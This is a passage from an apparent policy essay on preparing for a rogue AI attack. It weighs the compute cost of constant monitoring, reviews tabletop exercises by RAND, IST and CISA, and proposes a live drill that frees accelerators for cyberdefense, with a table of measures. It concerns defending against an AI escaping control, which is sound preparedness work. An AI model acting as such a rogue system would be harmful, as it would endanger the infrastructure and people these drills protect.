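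The optimist's reply is convincing for investigating an attack and for much of finding flaws, but weaker for constant monitoring. OpenAI expects its new safeguards to add an average of 20% to the compute for parts of its training. If the five leading developers added 20% to half of the 3 million H100-equivalents they were using for research at the end of 2025, they would need 300,000 more, at least 20 times as much compute as the investigation. A small share might also be too little against a rogue AI that keeps growing, which no incident so far has tested.

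### A drill that would measure the inputs

Existing exercises mostly test how people make decisions. RAND's sessions on a rogue AI attack last two hours and require no preparation. Girven counted 52 RAND sessions across nine scenarios about advanced AI by October 2025, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation in which players had ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI developer.

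The US government's first exercise with companies on AI security incidents was a four-hour session with more than 50 experts, according to CISA. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that a second exercise tested a draft plan for sharing information and working together. AI companies also hold their own exercises, but Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that their disaster planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress.

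Participants in the RAND exercise wanted a plan for quickly developing and deploying AI for cyberdefense, but nobody there measured how many accelerators an operator could free by the next morning. Wasil and colleagues recommended regular drills, which must use real machines to check that the response works in a real crisis.

A useful first drill could involve a developer, a cloud company and a government cyber agency. They would agree on a month but not a date, and the cloud company would pay customers who volunteered to have their jobs interrupted. When the alarm came, it would free 1,000 accelerators, and the defenders would use them to search software in which the organizers had hidden known flaws. The participants would record:

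| Measure | What to record | Input it would improve |
|---|---|---|
| Notice given | Time from the alarm to the owner's consent, and the warning each customer received | r |
| Chips freed | Accelerators cleared after an hour, a day and a week, compared with the number promised | y |
| Compatibility | Share of freed chips that run the model and pass the same accuracy tests | k |
| Speed | Tokens per second, compared with the developer's own machines | e |
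| Time to first useful result | Time until a reviewer confirms a hidden flaw and a working fix | Amount (b) |
| Harm to displaced users | Hours of lost work, failed restarts and missed deadlines | The acceptable limit on y |

The organizers could plant a harmless sign of tampering on a few servers to see whether the checks catch it. They could also set up a fake hospital account, hidden behind two layers of suppliers, to see whether operators cut it off by mistake.

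Renting 1,000 H100-equivalents for a week costs about $500,000 at $3 an hour, so cost is not a good reason to skip the drill. It should be run once at a quiet hour and once at a busy one, and at both a familiar site and an unfamiliar one. A later drill with 10,000 accelerators would test whether storage can load the model onto that many machines at once. Even then, volunteers who have agreed to an interruption will probably cooperate more than customers who haven't, so the measured values of r and y would be closer to upper limits than to averages.
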